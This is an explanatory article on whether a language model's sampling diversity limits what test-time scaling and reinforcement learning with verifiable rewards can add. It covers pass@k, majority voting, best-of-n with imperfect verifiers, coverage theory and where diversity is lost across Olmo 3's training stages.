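# Does a language model's sampling diversity limit what test-time scaling and reinforcement learning can add?

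## What is the claim, and what does diversity mean here?

A language model can give different answers to the same question because software picks each piece of its text partly at random. Developers use that randomness in two ways to get better results without collecting new human-written data. They can draw many answers to one question and select among them, which is a form of *test-time scaling*, or spending more computation when answering. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Both methods rely entirely on answers that the model produces, so many researchers hold that a model gains less from them once its answers have become alike. *Sampling diversity* is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a difference.

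### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model assigns 80% to "add" and 20% to "multiply" at temperature 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated draws give the same answer. An early token can determine which method the rest of a solution uses, so a modest change in these probabilities can change the whole set of answers.

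### The stages of training, and the loose term "base model"

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the usual order of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training comes first and uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly crawled text. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then the model trains briefly on long documents. These three stages produce the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference tuning uses pairs of answers to shift probability towards the better answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last, although Ettinger and colleagues also release a variant, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to RLVR.

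In RLVR, a program grades each attempt, so no human judge is needed. The program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and returns a pass or a fail. Training then raises the probability of attempts that passed and lowers that of attempts that failed. The common algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against others at the same problem, so under a pass-or-fail reward it learns only from a *mixed group*, in which some attempts pass and some fail.

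Researchers use "base model" loosely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) names Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct as its primary base model, though its developers had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate a much stronger model's worked solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from true base models for mathematics but from fine-tuned ones for code, as the paper explains. The neutral term is *starting model*, meaning whichever model a given stage of training begins from. Fine-tuning can itself narrow a model's answers or bring new problems within its reach, so the claim that "reinforcement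 learning cannot exceed the base model" means different things depending on which model the speaker has in mind. Even a true base model may have been trained on more than raw text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step thinking in their mid-training mix.

### Selecting among many answers

*Best-of-n* draws n answers and returns the one that a second model, a verifier or reward model, scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, then used it to rank 100 solutions to each test problem. With a 6-billion-parameter model, performance improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They attributed the fall to the growing risk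 of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

*Majority voting*, or self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers per question from Google's PaLM-540B and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argue that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same final answer even when they take different routes, while mistakes lead to many different answers. If so, voting benefits from both varied reasoning and agreement on the final answer, so diversity in reasoning should be distinguished from diversity in final answers.

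### Counting success: pass@1 and pass@k

*Pass@1* is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A problem that a model solves one time in twenty has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of over 99%. For a given k, pass@k on a single problem depends only on p, the chance that one sample is correct. A model that makes a hundred different mistakes therefore has the same pass@k as one that repeats a single mistake, if p is the same. Diversity affects pass@k only through how p varies from problem to problem.

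Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch of answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard method. Draw n answers, count the c that are correct, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers from the n that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the measured accuracy of one in four into the simpler formula gives 0.44. Chen and colleagues prove that the simpler formula is biased, and its estimates are too low on average. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses it with 100 answers per problem, so the paper's figures for large k are probably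 slightly too low on hard problems.

Pass@k is the success rate best-of-k would achieve with a perfect verifier, and real selection falls short of it. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, that solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one answer each. When the model generated 100 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability, without running any tests, solved 44.5%.

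In the same experiments, the best temperature for a smaller Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The higher temperature made the model less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in a hundred. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of samples at higher temperatures.

Many papers use "coverage" to mean pass@k. The word is more useful for the probability a model puts on correct or high-quality answers to each problem, which underlies pass@k.

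### What can differ between two answers

Take the question "What is 1 + 2 + … + 10?" and two sets of three answers. The first set is one method in different words:

- "Pair the ends: five pairs of 11 make 55."
- "Matching smallest with largest gives 11 each time, and 5 × 11 = 55."
- "1 + 10, 2 + 9 and so on all come to 11, which makes 55 in total."

The second set keeps the wording and changes the method, with one slip:

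- "To add 1 to 10, use pairs: 5 × 11 = 55."
- "To add 1 to 10, use the average: 10 × 5 = 50."
- "To add 1 to 10, use a running total: 45 + 10 = 55."

| Measure | Reworded set | Changed-method set |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words and numbers that two answers do not have in common, averaged over pairs | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Distinct methods | 1 | 3 |
| Distinct final answers | 1 | 2 |

By wording the first set is the more diverse, and by method or final answer the second is.

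Diversity in meaning falls between diversity in wording and diversity in method. It is usually measured as the average distance between the embeddings of two answers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the effective number of different items in a sample. To calculate it, they make a table of the similarity between every pair of items, divide it by the number of items, and take the eigenvalues, which then sum to one, like probabilities. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. It is 1 when all n samples are identical and n when all are fully dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026).

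The Vendi score depends on the similarity function the user supplies. The changed-method set above scores 3 if answers count as similar only when they share a method, and 1.9 if they count as similar when they share a final answer. Most studies of language models measure similarity with embeddings, so their Vendi scores don't reflect differences that the embeddings don't capture.

Researchers compute *token entropy* from the model's probabilities, not from finished answers. It is the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token is certain and 0.50 for the 80-to-20 split described earlier. Applying the same formula to the shares of each final answer in a sample gives answer entropy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question on several mathematics benchmarks from ProRL, a small model given long RLVR training,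 and from its starting model. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after the training, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of that fall reflects fewer mistakes, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and a model that always answers these questions correctly has an answer entropy of zero.

Diversity in wording can also rise while diversity in meaning falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by the Olmo 3 base model with stories by its fully trained reasoning version. A measure of distinct word sequences was 0.23 for the base model and 0.80 for the reasoning version, while the average embedding distance, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

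Method is the hardest of these to measure, and arguably what most people mean when they say a model explores. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates against classical geometry. Annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. Word overlap and embedding distance often contradicted the human labels. In one example, two solutions built on the same discriminant argument scored as more different than two that used different arguments in similar notation. Light rewording was enough to make same-method pairs score as more different than different-method pairs. The automatic measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one method from a set with two, but did much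 worse at distinguishing two from three. An embedding score is therefore weak evidence of how many methods a model has kept for solving a problem.

### Where the worry began

The observation behind the debate dates from verifier experiments in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 epochs (passes through the training problems). The model's accuracy with a single answer at temperature 0 rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts at temperature 0.7 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues reasoned that a model that repeatedly sees the same solutions becomes overconfident and leaves much of the solution space unsampled. So they used the model after two epochs to generate solutions for the verifier, noting that diversity "begins to collapse" after that.

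They inferred the collapse from the falling success curve. They did not measure how the solutions differed, so the experiment could not show that lost variety caused the decline. Dang and colleagues later measured diversity directly in a 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 answers to each GSM8K test problem. As fine-tuning went on, the answers became less diverse in meaning, and there were fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps. The term *diversity collapse* is now used for any large loss of sampling diversity during training.

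### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that diversity predicts the gains. Models with more varied answers should generally gain more from extra samples or from reinforcement learning. A correlation would be enough to confirm this, but it could arise without diversity causing the gains. A weak model makes many different mistakes, so its answers vary, and it also has the most room to improve.

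The claim that diversity causes the gains means that changing diversity while holding accuracy fixed would change the gains. Much of the literature uses causal language. Karouzos and colleagues write that diversity collapse "undermines inference-time scaling methods", and Dang and colleagues write that it also harms later reinforcement learning. RRV and colleagues are more cautious, writing that exposure to only a few ways of solving problems "may limit" what reinforcement learning achieves. Testing a causal claim requires an intervention that changes the right kind of diversity and little else.

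The third version of the claim is that the starting model's samples set a *ceiling*. Selection methods necessarily have one, since neither best-of-n nor voting can return an answer that no sample contains. Reinforcement learning may not, because it changes the model during training, and an answer too rare to appear at the start may become common enough to earn a reward later. Yue and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the reasoning abilities of current RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They find *sharpening*, which raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, while their opponents find *expansion*, which raises both. Both sides test this with pass@k, not with any of the diversity measures. A model can produce varied text and never solve a given problem, or solve it every time in nearly the same words, so a ceiling could exist even if diversity predicted nothing.

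## Why do extra samples help less when a model's answers are alike?

An extra sample helps with a problem only if all the earlier samples failed and the new one succeeds. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the k-th sample adds $p(1-p)^{k-1}$ to pass@k. After the first sample, this gain is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, so extra samples help only on problems it sometimes solves. If a model always gives the same final answer to each question, a thousand samples per question will solve no more problems than one.

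### Pass@k over a set of problems

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight samples per problem, model A finds a correct answer 99.6% of the time, while model B still solves only half of the problems.

Pass@k over a set of problems is one minus the average of $(1-p)^k$, where p is the chance that a single sample solves a given problem. Because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in p (its graph curves upwards), spreading p out around the same average raises the average chance that all k samples fail. Among models with equal pass@1, pass@k is therefore highest for a model with the same p on every problem and lowest for one that always solves some problems and never solves the rest.

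If a model always gives the same final answer to a given problem, p must be 0 or 1 for each problem, as with model B. A model can also be like model B when its answers vary, because they can all be wrong. Variety raises pass@k only when it produces a correct answer where the other samples are wrong.

Dang and colleagues put this in terms of a mean and a variance. Write e = 1 − p for the model's error rate on a problem. Two samples both fail with probability $e^2$, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Hence

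$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-(\text{mean of } e)^2-\text{variance of } e.$$

For larger k there is only an inequality. Since $e^k=(e^2)^{k/2}$, and the average of a convex power is at least that power of the average, the average of $e^k$ is at least (average of $e^2$)$^{k/2}$. This gives

$$\text{pass@}k \le 1-\left[(\text{mean of } e)^2+\text{variance of } e\right]^{k/2}.$$

Dang and colleagues call the mean error the bias. Lowering the bias or the variance raises the bound. Two more hypothetical models show how much the bound can leave out.

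| Model | Success rates | Variance of error | pass@2 | pass@8 | Bound on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on every problem | 0 | 75% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| B | 1 on half, 0 on half | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 93.8% |
| C | 0.75 on half, 0.25 on half | 0.0625 | 68.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| D | 0.625 on four fifths, 0 on the rest | 0.0625 | 68.8% | 80.0% | 99.0% |

Models C and D have the same mean error and the same variance, so no formula built from those two numbers can distinguish them. Yet they are 15 points apart at eight samples, because model D never solves some problems. Variance strongly affects how much a second sample helps, but by the hundredth sample the benefit depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

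Dang and colleagues also tracked these quantities in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the model whose answers grew more alike during fine-tuning. On the GSM8K test problems, the mean error fell, but the error rates clustered near 0 and 1, so their variance rose. They attribute this to diversity collapse, in which the model settles on one guess per problem, either right or wrong. Higher variance does not by itself lower pass@k, though they say it directly explains the fall. If model A learned to solve half of its problems every time and stayed at 50% on the others, the variance would rise from 0 to 0.0625, but pass@2 would also rise, from 75% to 87.5%. Pass@k can fall only if p falls on some problems. So when pass@k falls while pass@1 rises, as it did in these experiments, the model has become worse at some problems while improving on average.

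Raising the temperature of the final model to 1.5 had the opposite effect, lowering the variance and raising the mean error. (Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model lowered both.)

These formulas assume that samples are independent, and independent samples often repeat one another. Dang and colleagues estimated what the same model would achieve if it offered its k most likely distinct answers instead. Across the fine-tuned versions of the model, ordinary sampling reached a pass@2 of at most 57% and a pass@4 of at most 67%, while distinct answers would have reached 76% and 83%. Closing this gap would be difficult because finding a model's most likely answers itself takes many samples, but the gap shows how many attempts repeat earlier answers.

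### How success grows with the number of samples

On a single problem, the failure rate $(1-p)^k$ shrinks exponentially, so with p = 0.5 each extra sample halves it. Progress over a whole benchmark is usually much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts at 128 competition math problems by Pythia, an older family of open models. On each problem, the negative logarithm of pass@k, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare, fell exponentially with k. The negative logarithm of the average pass@k over all problems instead followed a power law, $ak^{-b}$, where the constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark.

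The two findings are compatible because problems drop out at different times. After k samples, the model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k, and most of the failures that remain come from problems with p below about 1/k. The average failure rate therefore falls only as fast as the share of problems below 1/k shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues make this exact. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$, then for large k

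$$-\log(\text{pass@}k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. The formula comes from replacing $(1-p)^k$ by $e^{-kp}$ and integrating over p. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k implies a density of this shape.

The exponent b determines how quickly extra samples reduce the failure rate. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many samples. If more problems have success rates near zero, so that b = 0.5, halving it takes four times as many, and if b = 0.25 it takes sixteen times as many. Problems with p = 0 fail no matter how many samples are drawn, so the average failure rate can't fall below their share of all problems.

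A loss of diversity could do the most damage, with the least warning, on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose that training lowers a model's success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 0.001%. Its pass@1 drops by about one point, which an average over a benchmark would hide, but its pass@1000 drops from nearly 100% to 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure how the answers differed, so their data do not show that such a loss occurred. They conjecture that benchmark design partly explains why so many problems have success rates near zero, since designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty.

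Small success rates are also hard to measure. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a 37% chance of showing no success in 100 samples, so seeing none is weak evidence that its success rate p is zero. This matters for claims about ceilings. Schaeffer and colleagues address the problem by fitting a distribution of success rates, using the number of problems with no observed successes to estimate how much of the distribution is too close to zero for the samples to resolve. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error of their estimate was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the pass@k curve.

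### Majority voting depends on how the wrong answers are spread

Majority voting depends on how a model's errors are spread across wrong answers, but pass@k does not. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are split evenly over six wrong answers at 10% each, the correct answer is the most common one, and voting approaches 100% accuracy as the number of samples grows. If every error is the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60% of the votes, and accuracy approaches zero. Pass@k is the same in both cases for every k.

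The effect is large even with a few votes. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, take a pool of 20 answers, 8 of them correct, and draw nine at random to vote. If the 12 wrong answers all agree, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If all 12 differ, it is correct 97.8% of the time, because two matching correct answers are then enough to win. The chance that the nine include at least one correct answer is 99.9% either way. They prove that these two arrangements are the worst and best possible for any pool of this kind, so voting accuracy generally can't be determined just from which samples were correct. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong answers cannot all differ, and the best case is an even split over the wrong options.

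As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, at a speed that depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between that answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with K independent votes and m possible answers, the vote returns the most likely answer with probability at least $1-(m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$. In the example with six wrong answers, the margin is 0.3, so the bound guarantees at least 93% at 100 votes. A narrower margin requires more votes. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that when the correct answer leads by Δ, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ. For a lead of five percentage points, that is roughly 400 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithms. Voting needs more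 samples because the correct answer must appear more often than its nearest rival, whereas for best-of-n it must appear only once.

Once the vote has settled, further samples don't change the answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported that voting accuracy levels off quickly while pass@k keeps rising, and traced this to the gap between the top two answers. Voting with many samples makes any model resemble model B above, because accuracy rises from p to 1 on each problem where the correct answer is the most likely one and falls from p to 0 on every other problem.

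Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that majority voting helped on some questions and hurt on others in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With 64 votes per question, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because a minority of questions had larger gains. Both are small models without reasoning training, and the questions were very hard for them. The correct answer would more often be a stronger model's most common answer, so voting would hurt on fewer questions.

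Making a model's answers more varied therefore helps voting if it splits the votes for a popular mistake, but hurts if it takes votes from a correct answer that was ahead. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) contrasts voting with best-of-n, where any probability on the correct answer is useful even if several wrong answers are more likely. This contrast holds only while the verifier is reliable.

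### Best-of-n with a verifier that makes mistakes

With an imperfect verifier, best-of-n accuracy can be far below pass@n, and extra samples can lower that accuracy. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, it fell beyond about 400 samples.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time. Another 1% of its answers contain a subtle mistake, and the verifier scores these above correct answers. It scores all other wrong answers below correct ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the n samples include at least one correct answer and none with the subtle mistake, which has probability $0.99^n-0.79^n$. This is 20% for one sample and 81% for ten. It peaks at 83% with 14 samples, then falls to 37% with 100 and 5% with 300, while pass@n approaches 100%.

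A model with the same 20% success rate that never made the deceptive mistake would reach 96% at 14 samples and keep improving. Variety among wrong answers can therefore help voting, because no single error gets many votes, but hurt best-of-n, because one of the errors may be deceptive. A narrow model is not necessarily safer. If its one habitual mistake is the deceptive one, the verifier will choose it almost every time it appears.

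Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out the general trade-off. They define the verifier's error ε as the root of the average squared difference between its score and the true quality of an answer, over the answers that the model normally produces. They describe the model by a coverage coefficient, which compares it with some better way of answering:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

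Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer y, and $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability under the better way of answering. C is large if the model rarely produces the answers that the better one favours. For quality scores between 0 and 1, and once n is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-n behind the better way of answering is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon.$$

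The first part is the risk that no good answer has turned up yet, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of selecting a bad answer that the verifier overrates, which increases with n. Choosing the best of n samples can make a particular answer up to n times as likely as in a single draw, so a mistake that hardly affects the verifier's average error can account for most of its choices. The best n balances these two risks, and it is larger when the verifier is more accurate.

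For problems with right and wrong answers, the better way of answering can be the model itself restricted to its correct answers. If p is the chance that a single sample is correct, this restriction makes each correct answer 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. A sharper theorem from the same paper then applies, and the first part of the bound becomes $e^{-np}$. When p is small, this is close to $(1-p)^n$, the chance that all n samples are wrong. The theory of coverage therefore describes the same thing as the pass@k formula, but adds a penalty for the verifier's errors.

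Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every selection method, however much computation it uses. For any given level of coverage, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. A given amount of verifier error therefore does more harm when coverage is poor, and better selection cannot fully make up for it.

Their experiments match the theory at large n. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and used four reward models of different sizes to choose among them. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer with the smallest reward model and 13.1% more accurate with the largest. The samples came from the same model, so the quality of the reward model alone determined whether the extra samples helped or hurt accuracy.

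Huang and colleagues propose a selection method that relies less on high scores. It accepts each answer with a probability that rises with its score, and a separate setting limits how much scores count. Drawing more samples then cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. With the weakest reward model, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the strongest, it did about as well as ordinary best-of-n. A careful selection method can therefore avoid the harm from a poor verifier, but it cannot recover much of the gain that a good verifier would have provided.

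### The coverage principle

If the value of extra samples depends on the probability of good answers, developers would like to know which training produces a model that has it. The usual measure of progress in pre-training is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each next token in real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this can be the wrong guide. They propose a measure called the coverage profile. For a target way of answering π, such as the distribution of the training data, and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

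$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

The measure is how often, for a prompt x and a response y drawn from the target, the model gives y a probability at least N times smaller than the target does. Despite the name, a low value is good. If the target gives a solution 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, so the solution counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000. This matches the idea that a model with more attempts can still find good answers that it gives less often.

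Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is enough for best-of-n with a perfect verifier to nearly match the target's success rate. If the fraction $\text{Cov}_M$ of the target's responses missing at level M is at most one half, drawing $2M\log(1/\delta)$ samples brings best-of-n within $\text{Cov}_M+\delta$ of that rate. With M = 100, 5% missing and δ = 1%, about 920 samples are enough to come within six percentage points.

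Good coverage is also necessary, as a short proof shows. Suppose a task rewards only the responses that the model is at least 2N times less likely to produce than the target is. One sample from the model then earns the reward with at most 1/(2N) times the target's probability, so the chance that any of N samples earns it is at most half the target's probability. Best-of-N therefore falls short of the target by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$.

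That argument relies on choosing the task after seeing what the model lacks. It shows that a model with poor coverage will fail at *some* task, but a particular task may never reward the missing responses. Suppose the target solves a problem by ten methods equally often, while the model always uses one of them. Nine tenths of the target's solutions are missing at every N, yet the model solves the problem every time. A weaker version of the measure, which compares only the probabilities of final answers, would show no shortfall. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that this answer-level version is enough for tasks where only the final answer counts. It is also closer to what pass@k measures, though the full version better matches what people mean by preserving several methods.

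Cross-entropy can mislead because it is an average of logarithms, while coverage depends on the tail. Apart from a constant that no model can remove, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the target's responses. $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of responses for which that logarithm is at least log N. A low average does limit the tail, since $\text{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). But the divergence adds up over a response's tokens, so a model that is off by only 0.01 per token has a divergence of 10 over a thousand tokens. At N = 1,000, the upper bound on $\text{Cov}_N$ is then 169%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100% anyway.

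Actual coverage can be much better than that. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs of different depths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not change. One reason, according to their main theorem, is that training on next tokens tends to improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, because when a model misses many of the target's responses, each one greatly lowers its likelihood.

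Cross-entropy can also improve while coverage gets worse. In a second experiment, 90% of the graphs required one rule for choosing among the valid paths and 10% required the opposite rule. The model could not distinguish the two kinds of graph. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but the coverage profile first improved and then deteriorated as the model fit the common rule better at the expense of the rarer one.

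Suppose the model follows the common rule with probability q on every graph and the rarer rule otherwise. At q = 0.5, its cross-entropy is 0.69, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.9, which matches the share of graphs that follow the common rule. There the loss falls to 0.33 and pass@1 rises to 82%, but pass@8 drops to 95.7%. Eight attempts are therefore more likely to include a correct answer when the model uses both rules equally often than when it matches how common each kind of graph is.

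In the experiment, the version of the model with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one for large N. Chen, Huang and colleagues chose a better one with a tournament. They compare each candidate with every rival and count the held-out examples to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability. They then pick the candidate whose largest count against any rival is smallest. The evidence comes from small models on artificial graphs, and the main theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the training data exactly. The proofs about best-of-n don't need that assumption, but they do not carry over to reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues leave open how much coverage reinforcement learning requires.

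## Where in training does a model lose diversity, and is the loss always harmful?

Models lose much of their diversity after pre-training, but researchers have disagreed about which later stage causes the loss. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, and other researchers have since attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers can measure diversity after each stage in the Olmo 3 family because its developers released the model at every stage, along with the training data.

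### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 models trained from it along three lines. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference tuning and RLVR followed. The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its SFT answers left out the reasoning and came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with different rewards.

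The 15 test tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers for each prompt at temperature 0.6. They mainly measured diversity in meaning, using embedding distance. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
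|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers in a sample, was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from the finished Think or Instruct model.

The Think and Instruct lines were trained with the same methods in the same order but lost diversity at different stages, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss more to the data than to the method. Two related teachers produce similar answers, and a model trained to imitate them learns that narrow range of answers. By the time preference tuning began, the Think line had little diversity left to lose, while the Instruct line still had some.

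This comparison is weakened because SFT in the Instruct line started from the Think model after its own SFT. The 38% is therefore the loss that remained after a second round of fine-tuning reversed part of a 62% loss. Broader data may explain the recovery, but no experiment in the study varied only the number of teachers. The two lines also finished at almost the same level, so the data seem to have affected when the loss happened more than its final size.

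The RL-Zero models changed much less than Instruct and Think, so their 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems with one answer, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, where reinforcement learning was the last stage, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before measuring, so all these figures describe final answers, not reasoning paths. A Think model could try several methods in its reasoning and then write up the result the same way each time.

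### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing token by token. Their *branching factor* is the effective number of next tokens that a model chooses between. If H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers and N is the length in tokens, then

$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

A model that always puts all its probability on one next token has a branching factor of 1, and one that always splits it evenly among three tokens has a branching factor of 3. The factor multiplies with each token, so over ten tokens a factor of 1.2 allows the equivalent of about six equally likely continuations, while a factor of 12 allows about 62 billion.

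In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the branching factor was typically two to five times lower after fine-tuning and preference tuning than in the base model. At the start of an answer it fell as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor reflects wording as well as method, so a model that always opens with the same polite phrase has a low branching factor there even if its solutions later diverge.

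Yang and colleagues also found that the stage that reduces diversity most can vary within one model family. When 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models wrote stories, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

Another experiment tested how fine-tuning produces the narrowing. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, but a small instruction-tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly after them. Yang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly steers a model towards openings that already had predictable continuations in the base model. If so, other ways of answering may remain in the model even though ordinary sampling rarely produces them.

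### Does reasoning before the answer make answers alike?

Think models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which could itself make their answers similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models answered immediately. The final Think model's accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 77% to 49% on algebra problems. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights.

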